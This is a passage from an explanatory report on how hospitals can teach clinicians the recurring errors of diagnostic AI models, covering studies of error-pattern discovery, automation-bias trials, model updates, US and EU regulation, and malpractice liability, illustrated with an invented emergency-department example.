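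Mozannar and colleagues illustrate this with a group of images of highways at night with no cars. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the empty road, because the captions mentioned cars only when there were some. The software then found a similar image from outside the group, a city street at night with many cars. After two rounds, the description specified an uncongested highway.

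The missing cars are like the missing chest pain in Dr Lind's pattern. Notes often leave out symptoms that a patient doesn't have, so a language model that reads only the notes of the forty older patients might never mention chest pain. Comparing them with a patient outside the group who had the same age, diabetes and nausea, but also had chest pain and a correct list, would show what was missing.

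In a separate test, the software had to name the object that a set of images had in common. It described pictures of apples as "fruit" when it was given no examples from outside the group, and as "apple" when it was. But the average improvement was small. After ten rounds, the similarity between the descriptions and the right names rose from 65.1 to 68.0 on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of about three points on each figure.

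### Teaching the patterns

Mozannar and colleagues taught each pattern as a short lesson. The learner saw the model's answer to one example, judged the example herself, and then found out whether she and the model were right. Next she read a description of the wider group, saw how well people and the model did on it, and learned whether to rely on the model there. She could also browse other examples. At the end, she repeated any lessons she had answered wrongly.

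The researchers tried this on two tasks. In the first, about 50 online participants in each condition looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with help from an image model. In the second, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, which also gave a one-sentence explanation. Some participants saw a recommendation beside each case to use or ignore the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

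| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with the model | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with the model, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with the model and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| People with the model and recommendations, after lessons | 79.9 | 73.7 |

For traffic lights, the lessons were associated with a statistically significant gain of 5.4 percentage points. Participants who had taken the lessons used the model's answer 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% for those who hadn't, so the lessons did not simply make people more suspicious. For the exam questions, the lessons made no difference.

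Even the successful result is weak evidence that written descriptions help. Another group took shorter lessons with cases chosen by Domino. They judged examples and were told the right answers, but didn't get the description of the wider group of cases. They scored 80.4%, and the 2.2-point difference from people who took the full lessons could easily be chance. Some of the benefit may have come from practice with feedback, which doesn't require a written description.

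Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of effect on exam questions. GPT-3.5-turbo's explanations sometimes included statements that it couldn't answer, so people already had some warning. The model was also about 20 points more accurate than people, so someone who learned to avoid it on its weak subjects might still do worse answering alone. By contrast, people and the image model were about equally good at finding traffic lights, so there was more to gain from choosing between them.

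### Whether the patterns exist and software can find them

Stringham and colleagues wanted to know why teaching users about language-model errors had failed. The errors might have had no patterns worth teaching, the software might have described the patterns badly, or the researchers might have measured the wrong result.

The researchers used questions that people had already sorted by subject or skill. They counted a subject or skill as worth teaching if the model got at least one in three of its questions wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). Among the health questions, two subjects met this threshold and together contained 36.7% of GPT-3.5-turbo's errors. Among the school mathematics problems, five skills met it for GPT-3.5-turbo and contained 37.6% of its errors, while only one met it for the newer GPT-4o and contained 11.2%. A hospital that changes its model may therefore have to teach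 its staff different patterns, and a different number of them.

The researchers then tested whether software could rediscover the subjects without seeing their names. They compared four methods:

- Direct prompting gives GPT-4o all the questions the model got wrong and asks what they have in common.
- D5 gives it wrong and right answers to compare.
- IntegrAI groups the questions by their vectors and describes each group, as before.
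- Mapper graphs build a network of overlapping groups and merge neighbours that contain many errors.

Another language model, o3-mini, rated how closely each description matched a known subject, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). On a sample of descriptions, its ratings agreed closely with a person's. The table gives the average rating of the best matches for the two health subjects. For the right-hand column, the software also received the reasoning GPT-3.5-turbo wrote while answering.

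| Method | Questions only | Questions and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 3.50 | 2.17 |
| D5 | 2.83 | 1.50 |
| IntegrAI | 2.67 | 2.83 |
| Mapper graphs | 1.67 | 1.83 |

Simple prompting came closer to the known subjects than IntegrAI did when both had only the questions, but IntegrAI came closer when both also had the written reasoning. The researchers looked at cases in mathematics where adding the reasoning had made the results worse, and found that the descriptions had drifted towards general remarks about difficulty and the number of steps. The health scores also come from only two subjects, so one better or worse description could change the average considerably.

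Stringham and colleagues found that a description rated 4 was usually detailed enough to teach, while one rated 3 often left out something important. No method reached 4 for virology. One description of the virology errors, "requires knowledge of specific medical or biological terms", was rated 2. A doctor who followed it would distrust the model on nearly every medical question.

The ratings also measure how well the software recovered known patterns but don't penalise it for proposing false ones, which matters in medicine. Direct prompting is especially likely to propose false patterns because it uses only the wrong answers. In the invented emergency department, it might well propose nausea, which is common among the errors even though the diagnostic AI's list is usually right when a patient has nausea. A hospital could catch this by counting the right and wrong lists for patients who fit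 the pattern, as it would to check a doctor's description.

### Whether people learn to predict errors

To examine the choice of measure, Stringham and colleagues asked participants to judge when they would use GPT-3.5-turbo instead of having them answer the exam questions. For each of 20 questions, participants said whether they would use the model, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then took lessons on the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same 20 questions again.

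Eighteen of the 20 participants predicted the model's failures better after the lessons. Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by a measure of the variation between scores, was 0.88, and researchers usually call values above 0.8 large. The lessons used the same descriptions that had not improved people's answers in 2023, so people seemed to have learned something about the model that the earlier measure couldn't detect.

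The average hides some losses, though. The table shows the share of correct predictions for several subjects.

| Subject | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Accuracy fell in the last four subjects, apparently because people matched the questions to the wrong description. The lessons never mentioned moral scenarios, but they described sociology questions, which the model usually answered well, and participants seem to have put moral questions under sociology. They predicted 16 failures on moral questions before the lessons and only three afterwards, although the model usually failed on them. People became too suspicious of the model on statistics and machine learning questions, probably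 because they connected these with a warning about calculations.

The fall in anatomy is much less certain. Each round had 400 answers spread over 15 groups of questions, so ten percentage points probably amount to only two or three answers. Still, this kind of confusion could easily occur in a hospital. A doctor who learns that the model does well on stomach complaints might trust its list for patients whose heart attacks look like stomach complaints.

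Most of the average improvement could also have come from learning when to choose "uncertain" rather than learning where the model fails. The researchers added five questions that matched none of the descriptions, for which the right response was apparently "uncertain". Nobody got any of these right before the lessons, and afterwards people got 63% right. If these were five of the 20 questions, as the total number of answers suggests, they added about 0.16 to the average score (0.25 × 0.63), compared with reported overall gains of 0.11 for participants with graduate-level training in computer science and 0.20 for the rest.

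No control group answered the questions twice without lessons, so some of the gain may also have come from seeing the same questions again. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried online workers, but in a pilot they trusted that only two of six had understood the task. GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model when the study appeared, and the subjects it was weak in are little evidence of where current models are weak. The experiment's method is more useful than its numbers, because a hospital could apply the same measure to its own model and staff.

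### Specific patterns and general warnings

A general warning that the model makes mistakes is easier to write than a specific one and can't single out the wrong kind of case, but it doesn't help doctors choose which cases to check. Suppose the doctors in the emergency department have time to check 100 of the 1,000 lists carefully. If they know only that 12% of the lists are wrong, they might check 100 at random and would find about 12 errors. If they know the pattern, they can check the lists for the 40 older patients and 60 of the others, and would find about 30 errors, 24 of them among the older patients.

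Most AI training for clinicians is closer to the general warning. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial in Pakistan to measure whether physicians with such training would still follow wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a study of physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

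Forty-four physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations. Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

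These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the adjusted loss in reasoning on those cases was about 28 points. The errors misled physicians despite their twenty hours of training, but all of them had taken it, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, leaves the same question open. Physicians with training and access to a language model scored 71.4%, while equally trained physicians with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. This gain is far larger than the two-point gain in the earlier experiment with 50 generalists and GPT-4. Training may explain part of the difference, but the trials also differed in their physicians and setting. The model alone still scored 11.5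 points higher than the physicians who used it.

A general accuracy figure doesn't seem to give much protection either. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) told five radiologists, truthfully, that a simulated AI had an AUC above 0.85. The radiologists read 90 chest X-rays without the AI and again with its results. The AI wrongly labelled four of the X-rays with cancer as normal. On those four, the radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan 2.7% of the time without the AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the results. That is only 20 readings per condition, and there was no comparison group without the accuracy figure. But the radiologists couldn't tell from the figure which X-rays to doubt, and it may have reassured them.

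Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on three other language models' ratings of the recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

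The trial didn't test the accuracy figure and the traffic light separately, so either could have produced the gain. It also used errors that researchers had inserted. Other language models may easily spot an inserted error but share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own, in which case the light would be green when the doctor most needed a warning. And a doctor who relies on a traffic light doesn't have to learn when the model fails.

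A limited search found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that taught clinicians a particular tool's recurring errors and compared them with clinicians who hadn't been taught. The closest example was the reader training for *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. The 22 readers, only one of whom had used AI before, watched a ten-minute video about the tool, then reviewed 100 cases that showed the AI's decision, whether the woman had cancer, and where any cancer was. This gave them the prompt feedback that clinicians seldom get at work. Because all the readers were trained, the study can't show what effect the training had. The study by Sossavi and colleagues has the same limitation, because all four second readers had read its one-page summary of common failure modes.

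A set of 100 cases may also be too small to reveal a pattern unless someone chooses the cases for that purpose. If the emergency department picked 100 patients at random, only about four would fit the description on Dr Lind's card, and the model's list would be wrong for two or three of them. A doctor could easily treat those errors as unrelated. A better lesson would include perhaps ten patients who fit the pattern, including some for whom the model's list was right. It would also include ten who nearly fit, such as older patients with diabetes and nausea who also have chest pain. These near misses would give doctors practice in deciding when the description doesn't apply, which is where the participants taught by Stringham and colleagues went wrong.

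### What a hospital should measure

A lesson can improve doctors' predictions of when a model is wrong without improving their diagnoses, or the reverse. Suppose two doctors take the same lesson and then doubt the model's lists for all forty older patients, so they would score the same on a test of prediction. One doctor discards the lists and writes her own, which include the right diagnosis for 12 patients, four fewer than the model's lists did. Her colleague follows Dr Lind's card and so considers the right diagnosis for 34.

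Training can also improve people's diagnoses without making them better at predicting when the AI will be wrong. *Tool and Trainer* (2025), probably another account of the first lung-nodule study by He and colleagues, compared people who had practised with an AI with people who had practised without it. When both groups had the AI's help, those who had practised with it were 81.3% accurate and the others 75.5%. But they also did slightly better when neither group had help, at 71.0% compared with 67.8%, so some of their advantage may have come from a better understanding of the scans. Researchers who teach a failure mode should therefore include some cases without the model, to find out whether the lesson has merely taught people more medicine.

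A hospital should judge a lesson mainly by whether doctors reach the right diagnosis, because correctly suspecting the model doesn't help the patient if the doctor then settles on another wrong diagnosis. It should also record doctors' predictions of when the model will be wrong, because they help explain why a lesson failed. If the predictions improve but the diagnoses don't, the lesson probably needs to explain better how to correct the model's error. If neither improves, doctors may be unable to recognise the affected patients from the lesson's description.

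How a trial measures diagnosis matters too. The registry entry for the Pakistani trial, *Trust or Verify* (2025), describes a score that combines plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. This score can reveal poor reasoning behind a lucky answer, but a doctor can also raise it without getting more diagnoses right. The researchers sensibly planned to report the final diagnosis separately.

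Accuracy across all patients is a poor measure of the effect of teaching one narrow pattern. If every doctor followed Dr Lind's card perfectly, doctors would consider the right diagnosis for 18 more of the 1,000 patients, raising the share from 88% to 89.8%. A trial would need about 4,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Among patients who fit the pattern, the share would rise from 40% to 85%, and a trial would need only about 15 patients in each group. Both sample sizes ignore the tendency of patients of the same doctor to have similar results, so a real trial would need more.

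The hospital also needs to check the patients who don't fit the pattern, because a lesson can harm them. The model's list is right for 864 of these 960 patients. Suppose the lesson makes doctors reject a tenth of those correct lists, about 86, and that their own diagnoses are right for 80% of the patients affected. About 17 patients would then lose a correct diagnosis, which would cancel nearly all of the benefit to the older patients.

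To detect this, the hospital could count the diagnoses that change from right to wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI. In 32 instances, or 0.6% of the diagnoses made with the AI's help, a pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it. The researchers separately counted how often a pathologist adopted the AI's mistake. The AI was right 97.7% of the time, so there were few mistakes to adopt. A hospital that teaches a failure mode would also need to count the patients for whom the model was right but the doctor overruled it because of the lesson.

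## Keeping written criteria valid and in use

A criterion that has passed its test holds for one version of a model, used on one hospital's patients, with the notes that hospital's doctors usually write. It can become false if the supplier updates the model, the patients or equipment change, or clinicians change what they enter, and a written record such as Dr Lind's card would not show that this had happened.

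### How a true criterion becomes false

Suppose the supplier of the emergency department's model replaces version 4.1 with version 5.0, which puts heart attack on most lists for older patients with diabetes and nausea. For the forty patients who fit the card, the model's list now includes the right diagnosis 36 times instead of 16. Suppose also that a doctor who discards the list and writes her own includes the right diagnosis 28 times.

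| What the doctor does | Right diagnosis considered with version 4.1 | Right diagnosis considered with version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the list | 16 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Follows the card (keeps the list, adds heart attack and tests for it) | 34 of 40 | At least 36 of 40 |
| Discards the list and writes her own | 28 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

A doctor who follows the card exactly after the update does little harm beyond ordering some unnecessary tests. But people shorten rules as they remember them, and some of her colleagues may now ignore the model whenever the patient is an elderly diabetic. Ignoring it helped 12 more patients than accepting the list would have with version 4.1, but with version 5.0 it means rejecting 36 correct lists out of 40 and leaves eight patients worse off overall.

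An update can also overcorrect. If version 5.0 listed heart attack for every older patient with nausea but dropped gastroenteritis, the card's correction would be useless, and the doctors would need a new criterion for the opposite error.

The error rate can change even when the model doesn't. During a winter outbreak of norovirus, a stomach infection, another forty older patients with diabetes might arrive with the same symptoms, and the usual list would be right for all of them. The model would be wrong for 24 of 80 patients, or 30%, half the rate on the card. The card would still be worth following, because the lists would omit just as many heart attacks. New equipment can have a similar effect, as Mayo Clinic's radiologists found when a new type of CT scanner produced images that crashed their artery program.

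Clinicians can also change the error rate by changing what they enter. A doctor may discover that typing "could this be cardiac?" produces a better list, but a new colleague who doesn't know this will still get the worse one. The card can also change what doctors enter. If it prompts them to order the ECG early and enter the result before they consult the model, the model has information that it lacked in the 24 original failures. The hospital might conclude that the error has gone and withdraw the card. Doctors would then stop entering early ECGs, and the error would return. To avoid this, the hospital should check the criterion using the notes as they stood when the patient arrived.

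### When a better model leads to worse decisions

Updates can also introduce errors on cases where users have learned to trust a model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she knows she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she has no reason to look for them there.

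They measure this problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

If version 5.0 fixes 40 of the emergency model's 120 errors but makes 15 new ones, the total falls to 95. The score is 865/880, or about 98%. Even with a score this high, all 15 new errors could be in young patients with chest pain, a group for which clinicians haven't learned to doubt the model's lists.

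To test the effect on people, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game. An AI called Marvin judged whether each of 150 objects was defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they used a slower method that was always right. Marvin began with 80% accuracy, so a worker who accepted everything would break even. A worker could make money only by learning which objects Marvin misjudged, such as blue squares.

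After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some groups. Workers did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced new ones, they did worse than workers whose AI had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn its error pattern again. Under the study's payment scheme, a worker who knew exactly which 20 of every 100 objects to reject would earn $3.20 per 100 objects. If she kept her old rule after the update, and all 15 of the new version's errors fell among objects she used to trust, she would earn 20 cents.

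The game had online workers sort coloured shapes, so it is weak evidence about doctors, and it understates the harm of outdated distrust. A worker who kept rejecting Marvin's answers after an update had fixed them lost only 4 cents each time, because her own method never failed. A doctor who rejects a correct list may replace it with a wrong diagnosis. The compatibility score also misses this harm. An update that fixed the error in Dr Lind's patients and changed nothing else would score a perfect 1 but make her card false.

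Developers could reduce the number of new errors an update introduces. When Bansal and colleagues retrained models on more data in the ordinary way, one model for predicting deaths in hospital became more accurate overall but was right on only 40% of the cases the old version had got right. They then penalised errors on such cases during training, and could often preserve more of the old version's right answers with little loss of accuracy. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, adjusted the training to individual users, which improved this trade-off by about 20% on average and by far more for some users. Only the developer can change the training, but a hospital can ask for a list of new errors or look for them itself.

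### Regulated devices and general language models

In the United States, makers of diagnostic devices normally have to submit significant changes to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2024, the FDA finalised guidance on getting some changes approved in advance (RAPS, 2024), and it issued the current version in August 2025. Under this guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each, so even a regulated device may not stay the same for long. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, these plans include performance requirements and either labelling or rules for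 notifying users, so the hospital has some chance of learning that a criterion needs checking.

Some diagnostic software falls outside these rules. According to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, such software must, among other conditions, not analyse medical images, support a professional's decision with recommendations, and let the professional review the basis for each one. A program that marks bleeding on CT scans is therefore a device, while one that suggests diagnoses from written notes may not be. The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the agency removed a passage that had made automation bias and time pressure, both common in emergency departments, relevant to whether software meets them.

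A hospital that uses a general language model over the internet has even less control. The supplier may offer dated versions that stay fixed for a while, but it eventually retires them. The product can also change while the underlying model stays the same. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists other parts that can alter its behaviour, including its built-in prompts, the way it looks up documents and its safety filters. A version number for the model alone wouldn't reflect changes to these parts. A supplier can also withdraw a tool. ICT&health's *De EU AI Omnibus snijdt in deadlines, niet in bureaucratie* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence, a language-model service for doctors, has been unavailable in Europe since April 2026 because the company believes it can't realistically meet the EU's requirements.

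### What regulators require in late 2026

The FDA's main document on known limitations and monitoring is still a draft, dated January 2025. According to MedTech Dive, it covers transparency, bias and the monitoring of devices after hospitals start using them. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the agency made finishing the document a top priority for the next 12 months, along with drafting advice on generative AI. FDA guidance is not legally binding, even when final.

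The FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper in August on devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no policy. One idea in the paper is for makers to monitor both their product and the general model underneath it. Another is for the FDA to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. If the FDA did that, more of a model's failure modes would be discovered only in use, and hospitals' own records of them would matter more.

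The EU has stricter rules, but most of them don't apply yet. Its AI Act classes a diagnostic model as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 13 requires the maker to tell users how accurate the system is and under what known circumstances it may endanger health. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system and tell the maker if it has reason to think that using the system creates a risk. A hospital that had tested a criterion like Dr Lind's would have such a reason.

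In 2026 the EU postponed these duties. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for medical devices, a year later than before, and 2 December 2027 for the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which includes systems for emergency patient triage. Some of the Act's requirements won't apply where existing device law protects patients at least as well, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. A companion Mondaq article on devices describes a pending proposal to move some software into lower risk classes and to give makers 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents. Software that no longer needed an outside assessment might also escape the high-risk duties.

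### A routine for maintenance

These rules mainly cover manufacturers' products. A hospital that writes its own criteria has to keep them up to date itself, starting with the version on each card. For a general language model, that entry should include the supplier's name for the model, the date, and any instructions the hospital has added to the prompt.

After each update, the hospital reruns the stored cases, several times each if the model's answers vary. Suppose version 5.0 gives wrong lists for 4 of the 40 older patients. By the same formula as before, the 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 23%. That range includes the model's overall error rate, so the cases no longer show a failure mode. The hospital should also rerun the other 960 cases, because any new errors will probably be there. If it finds 15 wrong lists that used to be right, someone should look for features they share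 and test any apparent pattern on new patients. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the hospital could rerun a small set of cases every week.

The hospital needs recent cases to detect a change in the patients, the equipment or the notes, because stored cases can't reveal one. An expiry date makes sure that someone looks at recent cases. For example, every six months the department could repeat its earlier test on the latest 20 patients who fit the card, which would again pass if at least seven of the lists were wrong. Even if the true error rate is still 60%, the card has about a 6% chance of failing at least once in ten tests, so one failure should lead to a larger check, unless the supplier has just updated the model.

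Each card also needs an owner to do this work and to replace or withdraw the card. Dr Lind knows the pattern best, but she may be slow to give up a rule she discovered, and she may leave. A colleague who didn't write the card could own it instead. When the owner withdraws a card, doctors need to be told that the model has changed, because they will still be in the habit of following the card. The owner should keep the old card and its cases on file because a later update could bring the error back.

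### Why doctors may not record disagreements

The routine depends on doctors continuing to write down where they and the model disagree. If Dr Lind disagrees with the model about 200 of her 2,000 patients a year and spends three minutes on each entry, that is ten hours of work a year. She may not benefit for months, and if the pattern is rare, her colleagues will benefit more than she does. A hospital could give her something in return by sending her the final diagnosis for each patient in her record, which she also needs to judge whether her doubts were right.

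She may also worry that the record could appear in court. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes a warning from Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors, that clinicians could be blamed for rejecting good AI advice and for following bad advice. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that US negligence law places liability mainly on the physician even when AI was involved, although a hospital may share it.

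An experiment suggests that disagreeing with an AI can make a doctor more likely to be found liable for a missed diagnosis. It appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, and Bettelheim (2026) reported it in November 2026 in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. Michael Bernstein and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits, in which a radiologist had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. They randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. Participants then decided whether the radiologist was liable. The table gives results for the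 brain bleed.

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | Just over 56% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| AI missed the bleed too, and how often its negative results are wrong | About a third |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the chest case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. According to Bettelheim, fewer of them blamed the radiologist if they knew the AI's error rate.

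In both lawsuits the radiologist had missed something real, so the results concern doctors who overrule an AI that is right. They can't show how jurors would treat a doctor who had good reasons for doubting the AI and recorded them. The percentages are also based on individual answers, while real jurors discuss the evidence and may change one another's minds. Actual lawsuits involving AI seem to be rare so far. Richard Anderson, the head of a large American malpractice insurer, has seen almost none, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026).

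Even so, fear of a lawsuit may influence what doctors do. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra scans and tests to protect themselves. Dr Lind's card fits that motive because it asks for more tests, but a criterion for false alarms does not. If a radiologist dismisses a mark because the program often mistakes calcium for blood, and the mark turns out to be a real bleed, the radiologist will be in the worst position in the table. Doctors may therefore be more willing to use criteria for missed diseases than criteria for false alarms, even if both are equally well tested.

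### Whether a written criterion protects or exposes

Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim* reports that insurers already advise doctors to explain their disagreements in the patient's notes. A tested criterion would strengthen such a note by letting the doctor write "I doubted the list because it had been wrong for 24 of 40 similar patients" instead of just "I doubted the list". Bernstein's results suggest that jurors take error rates into account. Bettelheim adds that, in other work by his group, double-checking the AI's results could make people less likely to find a doctor negligent. Dr Lind's card requires such a check.

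The same card would count against a doctor who ignored it. If she accepted the stomach complaints without ordering an ECG and the patient died of a heart attack, the patient's lawyer could show that the department had warned her. The card could also count against the hospital, especially if managers knew about the error and kept using the model without addressing the error, or left the card in place after an update made it false. Some American hospitals may be able to keep their analysis of errors out of court, because a 2005 federal law protects certain material they prepare for patient-safety organisations. That law doesn't cover the patient's record, and a card that doctors use in treatment would probably be harder to protect than the analysis behind it.

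On 9 November 2026 the American Medical Association decided to campaign for laws that protect physicians who decline to follow an AI's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data, Bettelheim reports. Such a law would make it safer for doctors to record an override. But if it protected every override equally, they would have no legal reason to check whether their doubts about the AI were justified.

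For now, a criterion that the hospital maintains probably protects the doctors who follow it, and the hospital takes on most of the added risk if it lets the criterion lapse. No court decision seems to have settled the question. A hospital that writes nothing down is not necessarily safer, because a patient's lawyer who obtained its stored lists and final diagnoses could count the errors as Dr Lind did.
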